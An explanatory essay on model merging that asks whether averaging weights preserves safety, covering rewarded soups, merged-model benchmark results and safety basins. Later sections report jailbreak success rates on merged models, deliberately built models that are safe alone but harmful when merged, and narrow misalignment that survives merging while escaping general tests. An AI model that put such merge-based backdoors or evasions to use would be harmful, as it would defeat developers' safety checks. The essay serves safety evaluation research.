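The merged network gets worse well before the midpoint. When B's weights make up a share t of the average, the network outputs (1 − 2t)² × x, which is 0.64x at t = 0.1 and 0.25x at t = 0.25. Accuracy is perfect at both ends and lowest in the middle, so it isn't quasi-concave.

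Even ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers often have thousands of neurons, so two networks that start from different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same order. One remedy is to reorder one network's neurons before averaging. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes methods that search for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Reordering would fix the example completely, but real networks also have differences that it can't remove.

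### Why a shared starting model helps

Fine-tuning two copies of one model largely avoids the problem of mismatched neurons, because the neurons start in the same order. The weights also usually stay close together, and averaging the weights of two nearby networks gives almost the same result as averaging their outputs.

The two-neuron network shows why. If both weights of the first neuron are c and both weights of the second are −c, the network computes c² × x. Network A has c = 1, and network B has c = −1.

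Now suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of A, moving one to c = 1.1 and the other to c = 0.9. The copies output 1.21x and 0.81x, which average 1.01x. The merged network has c = 1 and outputs x, so it differs from the average output by only 0.01x. If training moves the copies twice as far, to 1.2 and 0.8, the difference is four times as large, at 0.04x. For A and B, which are each a distance of 1 from their midpoint, the difference is x, the entire output.

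*Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) gives the general argument. When a network's weights change slightly, its output changes roughly in proportion. The two fine-tuned networks lie in opposite directions from their midpoint, so these proportional changes cancel when we average their outputs. The remaining difference between that average and the midpoint network's output grows with the square of the distance between the two networks.

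Merging two networks with close weights can still produce unacceptable behavior. If one network steers left of a pillar and the other steers right, a merged network that reproduces their average output will hit the pillar.

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss, the error that training reduces, stays low along the straight line between their weights. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues found that simple curves of low loss connect separately trained networks. This doesn't help with merging, because the average of two networks' weights lies on the straight line between them, not on the curve. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found that the loss often stayed low along the straight line between networks that started from the same weights but were trained on the same data in different orders.

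*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a shared pretrained model the most important condition for this property in language models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on large amounts of general data. According to the survey, later training usually changes the weights so little that the models stay within one region of low loss, while models trained from random weights end up in regions that are not connected. *Task Vector Descent* says that large networks seem to connect more easily, but that none of this guarantees that any two fine-tuned models will merge safely.

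### From model soups to rewarded soups

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues averaged models they had fine-tuned for the same task with different training settings, and called the results model soups. This averaging mainly evens out random differences between training runs.

Ilharco and colleagues then studied task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the model it started from. Adding several task vectors to the original model can combine skills, and subtracting one can weaken a behavior. Ramé and colleagues cite an example in which averaging an English summarizer with an English-to-French translator produced a model that could summarize in French.

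Rewarded soups apply the idea to models trained on different rewards. The method has three steps:

1. Start from one pretrained model and use reinforcement learning to train a separate copy on each reward.
2. Average the copies' weights in many proportions, and score each blend on a set of test examples.
3. Keep the blend that best fits what the user wants, and run it as an ordinary single network.

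Averaging the rewards instead would require a new training run for every weighting. Comparing 11 weightings of two rewards would take 11 training runs, while a rewarded soup needs only two.

The method relies on what Ramé and colleagues call a working hypothesis. Let Rₖ be the average score on reward k, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two trained copies. The hypothesis is that, for every reward and every t from 0 to 1,

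Rₖ((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) ≥ (1 − t)Rₖ(θ₁) + tRₖ(θ₂)

If this is true, the blend meets every reward threshold that both copies meet, because the right-hand side is an average of two scores, which is never below the lower one. The same holds for any number of copies.

The hypothesis is stronger than quasi-concavity, and it can even guarantee that blending two failing copies produces a passing model. Suppose one copy scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for faithfulness, the other scores 0.5 and 0.8, and the developer requires 0.6 on both. Both copies fail, but under the hypothesis an equal blend scores at least the averages of their scores, 0.7 and 0.6, so it passes.

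The guarantee covers only the average of each reward for which the hypothesis holds. A summarizer could keep a high average faithfulness score while inventing something terrible in one summary out of a thousand.

### Tests on a language model

Ramé and colleagues tested the hypothesis on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. For news summaries, they trained one copy using a reward model that scored completeness and another using a reward model that scored faithfulness to the article. They repeated the test with summaries of Reddit posts, answers to technical questions, movie reviews and responses from a general assistant.

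On each task, the blends' scores lay above the straight line between the two copies' scores, as the hypothesis predicts. For the two summary tasks, Ramé and colleagues also trained models on several weighted averages of the rewards. They compared the methods by hypervolume, which here means the area between a method's results and an ideal point, so smaller is better.

| Task | Rewarded soup | Averaged rewards |
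|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soup was about 8% worse on the news and about 1% better on Reddit, which is impressive for a method that needs only two training runs. We should expect similar results if training moves the weights only a little. Averaging two language models' raw scores for the next token, before they become probabilities, gives the geometric average of the probabilities. Merging the weights approximates this if the scores change roughly in proportion to the weights. When training penalizes drift, the geometric average over whole responses is the best policy for the averaged reward.

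Several features of the experiment probably kept the weights close. Training lasted only one or two passes through the data and included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also changed only a small set of added weights and left the original 7 billion unchanged. When Ramé and colleagues trained twice as long for news summaries, the blends still worked well.

One of their examples shows what average scores can miss. They list 11 summaries of a news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi that killed suspected vampires. The summaries change gradually from one copy's style to the other's, and all are readable. But the summaries from the four blends with 50% to 80% of the faithfulness model's weights include the claim that the mobs "arrested" suspected vampires, which appears in neither unmixed model's summary. This is a single story, but it shows that a blend can produce a claim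 that tests of the unmixed models would not reveal.

Blending models worked less well when the rewards conflicted more. Ramé and colleagues found that, for an image generator, blending models trained on two measures of beauty beat training on the average of the two. When they added a third reward for avoiding unsafe images, training on the average did better. The third reward tended to favor low-quality images, which the detector flagged less often. Ramé and colleagues suggest that conflicting rewards pull the models' weights further apart.

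They also proved that merging can find the best weights for any weighted sum of two rewards in a simplified case, where each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best weights, at the same rate in every direction. The best weights for the sum then lie on the straight line between the two rewards' best weights. If the rates differ across directions, merging may miss the best point. When the developer weights the rewards equally and each copy loses the same amount on the other's reward, merging falls short by at most 3% of that loss if the rates differ by a factor of up to 2, and by at most 17% for a factor of up to 10. Rewards often have roughly this shape close to their best weights, but there is no reason to expect it far away.

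### Two checkpoints in place of six training runs

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested merging on models that solve programming problems. They trained separate copies of one model on six rewards. The most lenient reward required a program to pass only tests with very short inputs, which a slow program can do. The strictest required it to pass every test, including those with long inputs that need an efficient method.

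On hard problems, the choice of reward mostly changed how the models failed. The table gives the results for a model with 32 billion parameters, averaged over three runs for each reward:

| Tests used in the reward | Ran out of time or memory | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs up to 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% |

Zheng and colleagues then merged a model trained on a lenient reward with one trained on a strict reward. As the strict model's share grew, failures gradually shifted from slow programs to wrong answers, while the share of problems solved barely changed. The merged models followed the same trade-off as the separately trained ones. This happened when the models reasoned without tools, when they could run code, and when they worked in a full terminal, as well as with a smaller model of 7 billion parameters.

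In the setting where the models could run code, the solve rate stayed nearly flat when Zheng and colleagues extended the line between the two models by half its length in either direction. Much further out, the resulting models often ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer.

They also built hybrids that took their first layers from one model and the rest from the other. These hybrids still solved 33% to 37% of the hard problems, about the same as the original models. Networks with differently ordered neurons would probably fail this test. In the two-neuron example, combining A's input weights with B's output weights gives f(x) = −x, the opposite of what both networks compute. The hybrids' success is therefore good evidence that the two models still used their neurons in compatible ways.

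The overall solve rate stayed flat, but results on many individual problems changed with the mixing weight. Across all the weights, including those beyond the two models, 24.4% of hard problems were solved at every weight, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at some but not others. Part of this variation is luck, since each model made only ten attempts per problem. But a developer who needs a model to solve one particular problem can't rely on the overall solve rate.

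### A running robot that merging breaks

Merging failed badly in a control experiment by Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, a paper about learning from several teachers who want different things. The task was to control a simulated running robot. Teacher A put 60% of the weight on one part of the reward and 40% on the other, which favored fast running, while teacher B reversed the weights to favor saving energy. The researchers trained one policy for each teacher, starting both from the same weights, and then merged them. They report the average return, or total reward, over five pairs of policies:

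| Share of B's weights | Teacher A's return | Teacher B's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

Both returns fall and rise together, so the middle blends are bad at running and don't trade one teacher's return for the other's. The results also violate quasi-concavity. The blend at 0.5 is the average of the blends at 0.2 and 0.8, so if teacher A requires an average return of 2,000, two acceptable policies have an unacceptable average, and a developer who tested only those two would miss the problem.

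Adikari and colleagues found better compromises with their own method, which trains several policies on different weightings of the teachers' rewards. Its best policies averaged 4,886 on their measure, which counts the less satisfied teacher's return twice as heavily as the other's. On the same measure, the blend at 0.5 would score about 600 and the best blend in the table about 1,840.

### How far training moved the weights

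The teachers' disagreement probably doesn't explain this failure, since their preferences differed only moderately. Ramé and colleagues successfully merged policies for a simulated humanoid even though the rewards differed more sharply. One reward counted only speed, and the other also heavily penalized large movements.

The more likely explanation is how much each policy had to learn after their training diverged. The humanoid first trained for 500 million steps on a shared reward for running, and each copy then trained for another 100 million steps on its own reward, so both copies could start with a running policy and adjust it. The programming models could also write programs before their training diverged. Adikari and colleagues say only that their two policies had the same initial weights, not that the robot could already run. If it couldn't, each policy had to learn to run separately,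 which would move the weights much further and could give the same neuron different functions in the two networks. Adikari and colleagues tentatively suggest that their policies had left the region in which merging works.

Neither the robot study nor the programming study reports the overall distance between the merged networks, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. A good test would be to repeat the robot experiment starting from a policy that can already run and measure the distance both times.

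There is also a theoretical reason to expect merging to get worse as training continues. In ordinary gradient training, each step moves the weights in the direction that improves the reward fastest. If two copies of a model each take one step on a different reward, averaging them gives exactly the result of one step on the average reward, because the average of the two directions is the direction for the average reward. After that, the copies are at different points and the equality is no longer exact. *Model Merging* (2026) makes this argument for task vectors. In its experiments, merging fully trained models gave no better results than merging models after a single pass through their data.

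*How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) likewise found that merging became unstable or failed when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was too large. In *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), a penalty that kept image classifiers closer to their pretrained weights made them merge slightly better.

Distance isn't the only factor. In *CABS+* (2026), merged models scored 79.15% after fine-tuning at a very low learning rate and 81.30% at a moderate one, but did worse at a higher one. The paper attributes the weak result at the low rate to the models changing too many of the same weights, which made their changes interfere.

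The tasks and the original model matter too. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that fine-tuned models merge better if the original model was already fairly good at their task. Such a model has less to learn, which fits the distance explanation, but the paper treats prior knowledge as a separate cause. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found that some combinations of tasks fail whichever merging method researchers use, and links this to differences in how the models represent the same inputs internally.

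Developers can also keep the copies from drifting apart during training. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, train one copy per reward, merge the copies after a set number of steps, and restart all of them from the merged model. Merging after every step is the same as averaging the rewards, and merging only once, at the end, gives a rewarded soup. Their analysis suggests that an interval in between may work best, but it assumes that losses are convex in the weights, which is generally untrue of real networks. This method also requires the developer to choose the importance of each reward before training, rather than afterward as with a rewarded soup.

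## Whether merged language models keep their safety properties

Averaging the weights of two similar models often gives a working model, but it may be less safe than either original. Safety is convex if mixtures of acceptable models are always acceptable. To test this, researchers need two models that pass the same safety standard, and they have to judge the merged model by that standard too. An unsafe merge is not evidence against convexity if one of the originals already fails the standard, or if each passes a different test.

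If a merged model scores worse than both of the original models on the same measure, there is some threshold that both original models pass and the merged model fails. The researchers therefore don't have to choose a threshold in advance.

Some popular merging methods don't compute weighted averages. TIES discards small changes that fine-tuning made to the weights and, where the models changed a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in one direction. DARE deletes changes at random and scales up the rest. The merged models usually lie off the straight line between the original models. An unsafe TIES merge is a practical problem, but it doesn't show that the set of safe weights is non-convex.

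### Merging models that are already aligned

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already refuses most harmful requests. They trained five copies on human or AI preferences about helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, or two of these together. They then merged the five copies using 13 methods and gave every model the same tests. Salad-Bench measures safety on harmful questions. OR-Bench uses harmless questions that look harmful, and a model scores badly if it refuses them.

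| Model | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| The five ingredients | 89.8–92.4 | 22.0–58.9 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| Rewarded soup | 90.9 | 50.1 |
| TSVM | 89.4 | 67.8 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 |
| DELLA-TIES | 88.0 | 70.0 |

The plain average and the rewarded soup are both weighted averages, and neither is less safe than the worst ingredient. But if a developer required a Salad-Bench score of 89.5, all five ingredients would pass, while the merges made with TSVM, TIES and DELLA-TIES would fail. These three merges score only 0.4 to 1.9 points below the worst ingredient, and repeating the experiment might well reverse the smaller gaps.

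DELLA-TIES has the lowest safety score in the table and the highest score for answering harmless questions, so it may be refusing fewer requests of every kind, harmful or harmless. Yang and colleagues average the two tests into one harmlessness score, on which DELLA-TIES gets 79.0 and the best ingredient model gets 74.6. A developer who looked only at that average would miss the drop in safety.

In a repeat of the experiment with a Mistral model, all 13 merges had safety scores between those of the least safe and the safest ingredient models. This was an easier test to pass, because the least safe ingredient scored only 74.8.

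*SafeMERGE* (2025) also found TIES unreliable. Ordinary averaging and a version of DARE gave similar results, while TIES improved safety in one experiment but made models worse, and sometimes more harmful, in the others.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested a whole line of mixtures. They took three aligned models and mixed each with a copy fine-tuned for mathematics, in steps of 20%. The table gives the share of 400 harmful requests that each model fulfilled, counting an answer only if two automatic judges both considered it harmful:

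| Share of the math model | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (aligned original) | 19.5% | 17.0% | 48.3% |
| 20% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 51.5% |
| 40% | 11.7% | 7.0% | 62.0% |
| 60% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 65.0% |
| 80% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 65.5% |
| 100% (math model) | 10.7% | 7.5% | 65.2% |

With a cap of 20%, every Qwen and Llama model passes, including all the merges. The Mistral merges also fall between the two models they combine, except the merge at 80%, which exceeds the math model by about one request in 400. Mistral's merges are unsafe because the original model's safety was weak and the math training weakened it further.

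The apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama is probably not real. Ma and colleagues traced it mostly to requests for copyrighted text, where the judges had flagged answers that didn't reproduce the text word for word. They also found that TIES and DARE-TIES gave nearly the same results as averaging. Each merge involved only one set of changes, so TIES had no conflicts to resolve, which may be why it did no harm here.

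### Passing fixed prompts but failing under attack

All these figures come from fixed lists of requests. Using 50 of the requests, Ma and colleagues also tried attacks that search for wording to get past a particular model's refusals. Under these attacks, the original Qwen model fulfilled 48% of the requests, the math model 36%, the 20% merge 38%, and the 60% merge 28%. For Llama, the original fulfilled 22%, the math model 10%, and the merges 6% and 12%. No merge fulfilled more requests than the worse of its two ingredients, so the results are still consistent with convexity. But a developer who used only the fixed prompts would consider the Qwen and Llama merges about equally safe, even though the Qwen merges fulfilled many more requests under attack.

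The merged models differed more on a set of prewritten jailbreak prompts. Qwen's math merges fulfilled 66% to 76% of the requests, and Llama's fulfilled 22% to 24%. In most cases, the weakness existed before the merge. A merge of Gemma-2-9B fulfilled only 2% of the fixed requests but 60% of the jailbreaks, compared with 64% for the unmerged model. However, a larger Qwen model got worse, from 54% before merging to 70% afterward. This could be a failure of convexity or a weakness of the math model, and we would need the math model's own score to tell which.

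Researchers have also deliberately built models that are about as safe as unmodified ones on their own but give harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time when merged, according to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026). *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* recommends attacking the merged model itself to look for vulnerabilities that combining the weights may have created.

### Merging back toward the base model

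A developer may also mix an aligned model with the base model it was trained from. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* does this to make models less overconfident. Its results contain small exceptions to its claim that no such merge is less safe than the base model. In the table, a higher toxicity score is safer, while a higher hazardous-knowledge score is more dangerous:

| Share of the base model | Gemma, toxicity | Gemma, hazardous knowledge | Qwen, toxicity | Qwen, hazardous knowledge |
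|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (aligned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 10% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 100% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Mixing 10% of the base model into an aligned model removes most of alignment's advantage on toxicity. At that mix, Gemma followed instructions almost as well as the aligned model (76% versus 77%), so a test of ordinary usefulness would not have revealed the loss.

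All nine Qwen merges have toxicity scores below the base model's, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. These comparisons all use the same base model score, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. If the base model happened to do well on this set of questions, all nine comparisons would be off in the same way.

Gemma's hazardous-knowledge scores are closer to the test we want because the two original models score almost the same. If the highest acceptable score were 57, both would pass and all nine merges, which scored from 57.2 to 58.8, would fail. This is probably because merging made the model more knowledgeable in general. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, an even merge scored 44.1%, while the aligned model scored 39.8% and the base model 42.4%.

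Developers usually welcome a merged model that scores higher than both of the models it was made from. But if the score measures a dangerous ability, the gain can push the merged model over a limit that both original models stay under. We therefore can't expect the same merges to preserve both a minimum for useful abilities and a maximum for dangerous ones, unless dangerous abilities respond to merging differently from other abilities.

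### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, asked how far they could change an aligned model's weights before it stopped refusing harmful requests. They picked a random direction d in the space of all the weights, scaled it layer by layer to match the size of the model's own weights θ, and tested models with weights

θ + αd

for different values of α. At α = 0.1, the change is a tenth as large as the weights themselves.

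Peng and colleagues changed the weights of four models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, by varying amounts. They measured safety by counting typical refusal phrases in the models' responses to 80 harmful requests. Safety stayed about the same near the original weights but collapsed almost all at once beyond a certain distance, while the models' general abilities declined gradually as the changes grew. The researchers called the region where safety held steady a "safety basin", and found that a model stays safe if fine-tuning keeps it inside that region.

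This is encouraging for merges of lightly fine-tuned models, but a basin around one model doesn't mean the set of all safe models is convex. Two separately trained models could each have a basin, with unsafe weights between them, just as the pillar stands between two safe sides.

Even a single basin need not be convex. Suppose a model had only two weights, and the safe region was a plus sign with four arms, each 1 long and 0.2 wide. From the center, safety is flat at first in every direction and then drops sharply. The points (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) are both safe, but their average, (0.4, 0.4), is not. The two points could represent two fine-tuned copies of the central model that each pass every test.

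If an aligned model stayed safe when its weights were moved in *every* direction up to some distance, the safe region would contain a ball. A ball is convex, so any average of two models inside it would be safe. Testing random directions can't establish this. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random direction is typically almost exactly at right angles to any particular one, with a cosine of about 0.00001. Such tests therefore reveal little about the line from an aligned model to a fine-tuned copy.

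How far a model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe depends on the direction. *AsFT* (2025) compared moves along the line between an unaligned model and its aligned version with moves in harmful directions. The model stayed safe over a long distance along that line but only a short distance in the harmful directions, so the paper calls the safe region a narrow basin.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a condition under which a short distance would be enough:

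change in the rate of unsafe answers ≤ L × distance from the aligned model

Here L is a limit on how fast the unsafe rate can change as the weights change. Suppose the aligned model gives 2% unsafe answers, the cap on unsafe answers is 5%, and two fine-tuned copies lie within distance D of the aligned model. Every average of the copies also lies within D, so all the averages meet the cap if L × D is at most 3 percentage points. But the paper did not estimate L, and it warns that L can be large and that the bound is "not a safety certificate". A tiny change in the weights can also change the whole answer if a model always writes its most likely next token.

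*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety basin as a connected region of safe weights around an aligned model. Any two points in a connected region can be joined by a path inside it, but that path need not be straight. A crescent, for example, is connected but not convex, because the straight line between its tips passes outside it.

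They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data shrinks the basin. They measured the basin's size as the average safety score of models with randomly changed weights, where higher is safer. After training on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of ordinary instructions, a Qwen model's score fell from 78.5 to 57.0, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. When they avoided examples that called for unusually large changes to the weights, the score fell only to 65.5 and the share of successful attacks rose only to 5.8%.

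A model can therefore pass its safety test and still be close to the edge of its basin. The models in Peng and colleagues' study fulfilled at most 2.5% of a longer list of harmful requests, yet their basins differed in depth and width. A developer who plans to merge models would learn more by also testing slightly altered copies of each one. The most useful copies are those altered in the direction of the other models in the merge.

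### Ingredients that pass different tests

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* describes a different kind of experiment, in which a refusal model was merged with a harm classifier and neither could do both jobs beforehand. The classifier graded 77% of medical requests correctly on a four-level scale of harm but refused only 0.8% of attacks. The refusal model refused 88% of attacks but graded only 0.8% of requests correctly. Merging kept most of the refusals, but even the best merge graded only 12.9% of requests correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing.

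If a developer requires both skills, both of the original models fail, so the bad merges are not evidence against convexity, the claim that a mixture of acceptable models is also acceptable. If either skill is enough, the merged models pass because of their refusal skill.

Choudhary and colleagues think refusal won mainly because its training changed the weights more. In every layer, its task vector was four to five times as long as the classifier's. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not cancel each other out. An even average halves both, but half of the refusal vector is still longer than the whole classifier vector. TIES increases this advantage because, when the two changes to a weight conflict in direction, it usually keeps the direction of the larger one. Refusal won 73.5% of these conflicts.

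The researchers had trained the refusal model on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000. When they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the number of large weight changes fell by a factor of about 40. The merged models from three of the four merging methods still graded at most 10.5% of requests correctly. The model merged with the fourth method, DARE-TIES, graded 20% correctly but refused only 29.2% of attacks.

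The size of the changes therefore seems to matter, but it does not explain everything. The retrained model was also worse at refusing to begin with, at 77%, so the experiment does not separate the effect of size from the effect of the behavior's strength. A better test would rescale the original two task vectors to the same length before merging them. Choudhary and colleagues leave that test for later work.

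### Adding a misaligned model

Merges that include an unsafe model can't test convexity either, but they matter to anyone who downloads models from strangers. Choudhary and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", which found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety.

Ma and colleagues merged the original Qwen model with an "uncensored" model, whose makers had removed its refusals. The original fulfilled 19.5% of harmful requests, and the uncensored model fulfilled 60.3%. A merge with a 20% share of the uncensored model fulfilled 26.8%, and one with a 60% share fulfilled 46%, so the rate rose roughly in proportion to the uncensored model's share.

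Another kind of misalignment fades much faster. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful advice sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They merged the medical models with the financial ones and with a harmless model.

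The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after merging. When two misaligned models were merged, 100% would mean that the merged model's misalignment rate equaled the weighted average of their rates.

| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
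| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Merging two misaligned models kept 83% to 96% of the misalignment at every mixing weight tested. The two models had learned from different bad advice but shared a broader misalignment, and averaging preserved it, just as averaging reward models preserves their shared biases. Two unacceptable models can have an acceptable average, but we shouldn't expect this when they are unacceptable for the same reason.

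Merging a misaligned model evenly with a harmless one removed nearly all of its broad misalignment, but its narrow harmful behavior was harder to remove. When the harmless model had a 40% share, the Qwen medical model kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its tendency to give bad answers to medical questions. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two behaviors in 28 combinations of model and mixing weight. The narrow behavior survived significantly better in 22 of them, and the broad behavior did not survive significantly better in any.

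A developer might merge a suspicious model with a harmless one, ask a range of general questions, and find nothing wrong, even though the merged model still gives dangerous medical advice. To catch this, the developer would also need to test the subject on which the suspicious model behaves badly, which is hard if nobody knows what that subject is.

The result depends partly on the harmless partner model. In most of these experiments, the researchers rescaled the partner's changes to the same size as the misaligned model's. Without this step, one strongly aligned partner removed both the broad and the narrow behavior even when it made up only 10% of the merge. All the merges used adapters, which are small sets of added weights, so averages of complete models might behave differently.

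Emergent misalignment may itself be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was very sensitive to minor details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

### A skill that merging could not assemble

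Zhou and Rodolà also looked at a skill that might help people audit AI systems. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about the numbers another model computes as it runs. They used one oracle trained to classify these numbers, one trained to answer questions about the other model's instructions, and one trained on both tasks. They asked each oracle to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had practiced.

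The jointly trained oracle found the word in 23.7% of cases. Neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%, and none of their merges exceeded 12.6%, whatever the merging method or weights. If an auditor needed a 20% success rate, both single-task oracles and every merge would fail. This shows a limit on what merging can build, but it doesn't show that a merged model is less safe than the models it was made from.

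The researchers traced the limit to the weights. They combined the two single-task oracles' weight changes to match the joint oracle's changes as closely as possible. For a Qwen model, the best combination accounted for only 37% of the joint changes, measured by their squared size, and allowing different proportions in different parts of the network raised this only to 40%. The best combination found the secret word in 9.7% of cases. Gradually adding back the missing part raised the success rate steadily to 23.7%, although the missing part never found the word on its own.

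## Different acceptable policies in different systems

A developer can run two models side by side, unchanged, instead of merging them. But systems that are each acceptable alone can still be unacceptable together.

### Left or right

Suppose two self-driving cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. A single coin toss that sets the side for all cars is safe, because every car follows the same convention. If each car tosses its own coin, two cars that meet will choose different sides half the time and crash.

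Cars can crash even if none of them randomizes. If 10% of cars always keep left and 90% always keep right, 18% of random meetings end in a crash (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Each car might still have a perfect record in tests with cars from the same manufacturer.

Whether the acceptable set is convex again depends on the space. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second cars keep left. If the cars choose independently, they crash with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is 0 when both probabilities are 0 and when both are 1, but ½ when both are ½, so the safe set is not convex. We can instead list the probabilities of the four possible combinations:

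- a: both cars keep left
- b: the first keeps left and the second keeps right
- c: the first keeps right and the second keeps left
- d: both cars keep right

The chance of a crash is now b + c, so if two lists keep it within a cap, every weighted average of them does too. The even average of the two conventions is the shared coin toss, (½, 0, 0, ½), which never causes a crash. Separate tosses give (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the cars crash half the time. Each car keeps left half the time in both cases, so a tester who watches only one car can't tell shared tosses from separate ones.

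### What a shared signal supplies

If the cars belong to competing companies, it also matters whether each company would stick to its policy. Suppose each car scores 1 if the two pass safely and 0 if they crash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen policies in which nobody can score more on average by changing only their own. If the other car keeps left with probability q, keeping left scores q on average and keeping right scores 1 − q. A car should therefore keep left if q is above ½ and right if q is below ½. If q is exactly ½, either choice scores the same on average.

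This game has three Nash equilibria: both cars always keep left, both always keep right, or both toss their own fair coins. If we average the first two with weights of 75% and 25%, each car keeps left 75% of the time. That is not an equilibrium, because each car would do better by always keeping left. The set of Nash equilibria is therefore not convex.

Aumann introduced a broader concept, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974 and studied it in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). A mediator draws one of the four combinations at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each car which side to take. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither car can gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

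When the mediator tells the first car to keep left, the second car's instruction is "left" with a probability proportional to a and "right" with a probability proportional to b. Obeying is best if a ≥ b. The other three instructions give similar conditions, so the full list is

a ≥ b, d ≥ c, a ≥ c, d ≥ b

If two sets of probabilities satisfy these inequalities, so does any weighted average of them, which makes the set of correlated equilibria convex. The same proof works for every finite game, because each inequality compares two weighted sums of the probabilities. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so any lottery over Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium too, provided that all players see its result.

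Separate 75/25 tosses give a = 56.25%, b = c = 18.75% and d = 6.25%, which fails the test because d is less than c. When a car's coin lands on "right", the other car is probably on the left, so the first car should ignore its coin. Separate fair tosses pass, since all four probabilities are equal. But an equilibrium only guarantees that no car can improve the outcome by acting alone, and fair tosses still cause a crash in half of all meetings.

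With a shared toss, each car can predict what the other will do because both see the same result, while a private toss reveals nothing about the other car. The signal doesn't have to be random. A law to keep left, or even to keep left on even dates, works just as well if everyone knows it.

Private instructions can sometimes do better than a public coin toss. One of Aumann's examples fits two cars at a one-lane bridge, where each can yield or go:

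| | Second car yields | Second car goes |
|---|---|---|
| First car yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First car goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the first car's score. If a public toss decides who goes, each car averages 4.5. In the Nash equilibrium that treats the cars alike, each yields two-thirds of the time and averages 4.67, but both go and crash in one meeting out of nine. A mediator who picks with equal probability among the three combinations without a crash gives each car an average of 5. A car told to yield would go if it knew that the other car would yield, but it doesn't know that, so it averages 4 by yielding and 3.5 by going.

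*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reports that in recent laboratory experiments, the vast majority of participants followed a mediator's recommendations, though their reasons for doing so were hard to tell apart.

A shared signal can't make players obey when disobeying always gives them a higher payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Convexity can also fail when a game is repeated. Prokopovych and Smith (2003) studied infinitely repeated games in which players act on both public and private information. They found that the payoffs from correlated equilibria need not form a convex set if the equilibrium has to hold at every stage.

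### Combining abilities

The cars crash because their policies do not match, but systems can also be dangerous together because each supplies something the other lacks. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* using three capabilities: u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f. The only rule is that having both u₁ and u₂ unlocks f. Neither an agent with only u₁ nor one with only u₂ can reach f, but together they can. For example, if one agent can read a company's confidential files and another can email outsiders, together they can leak the files.

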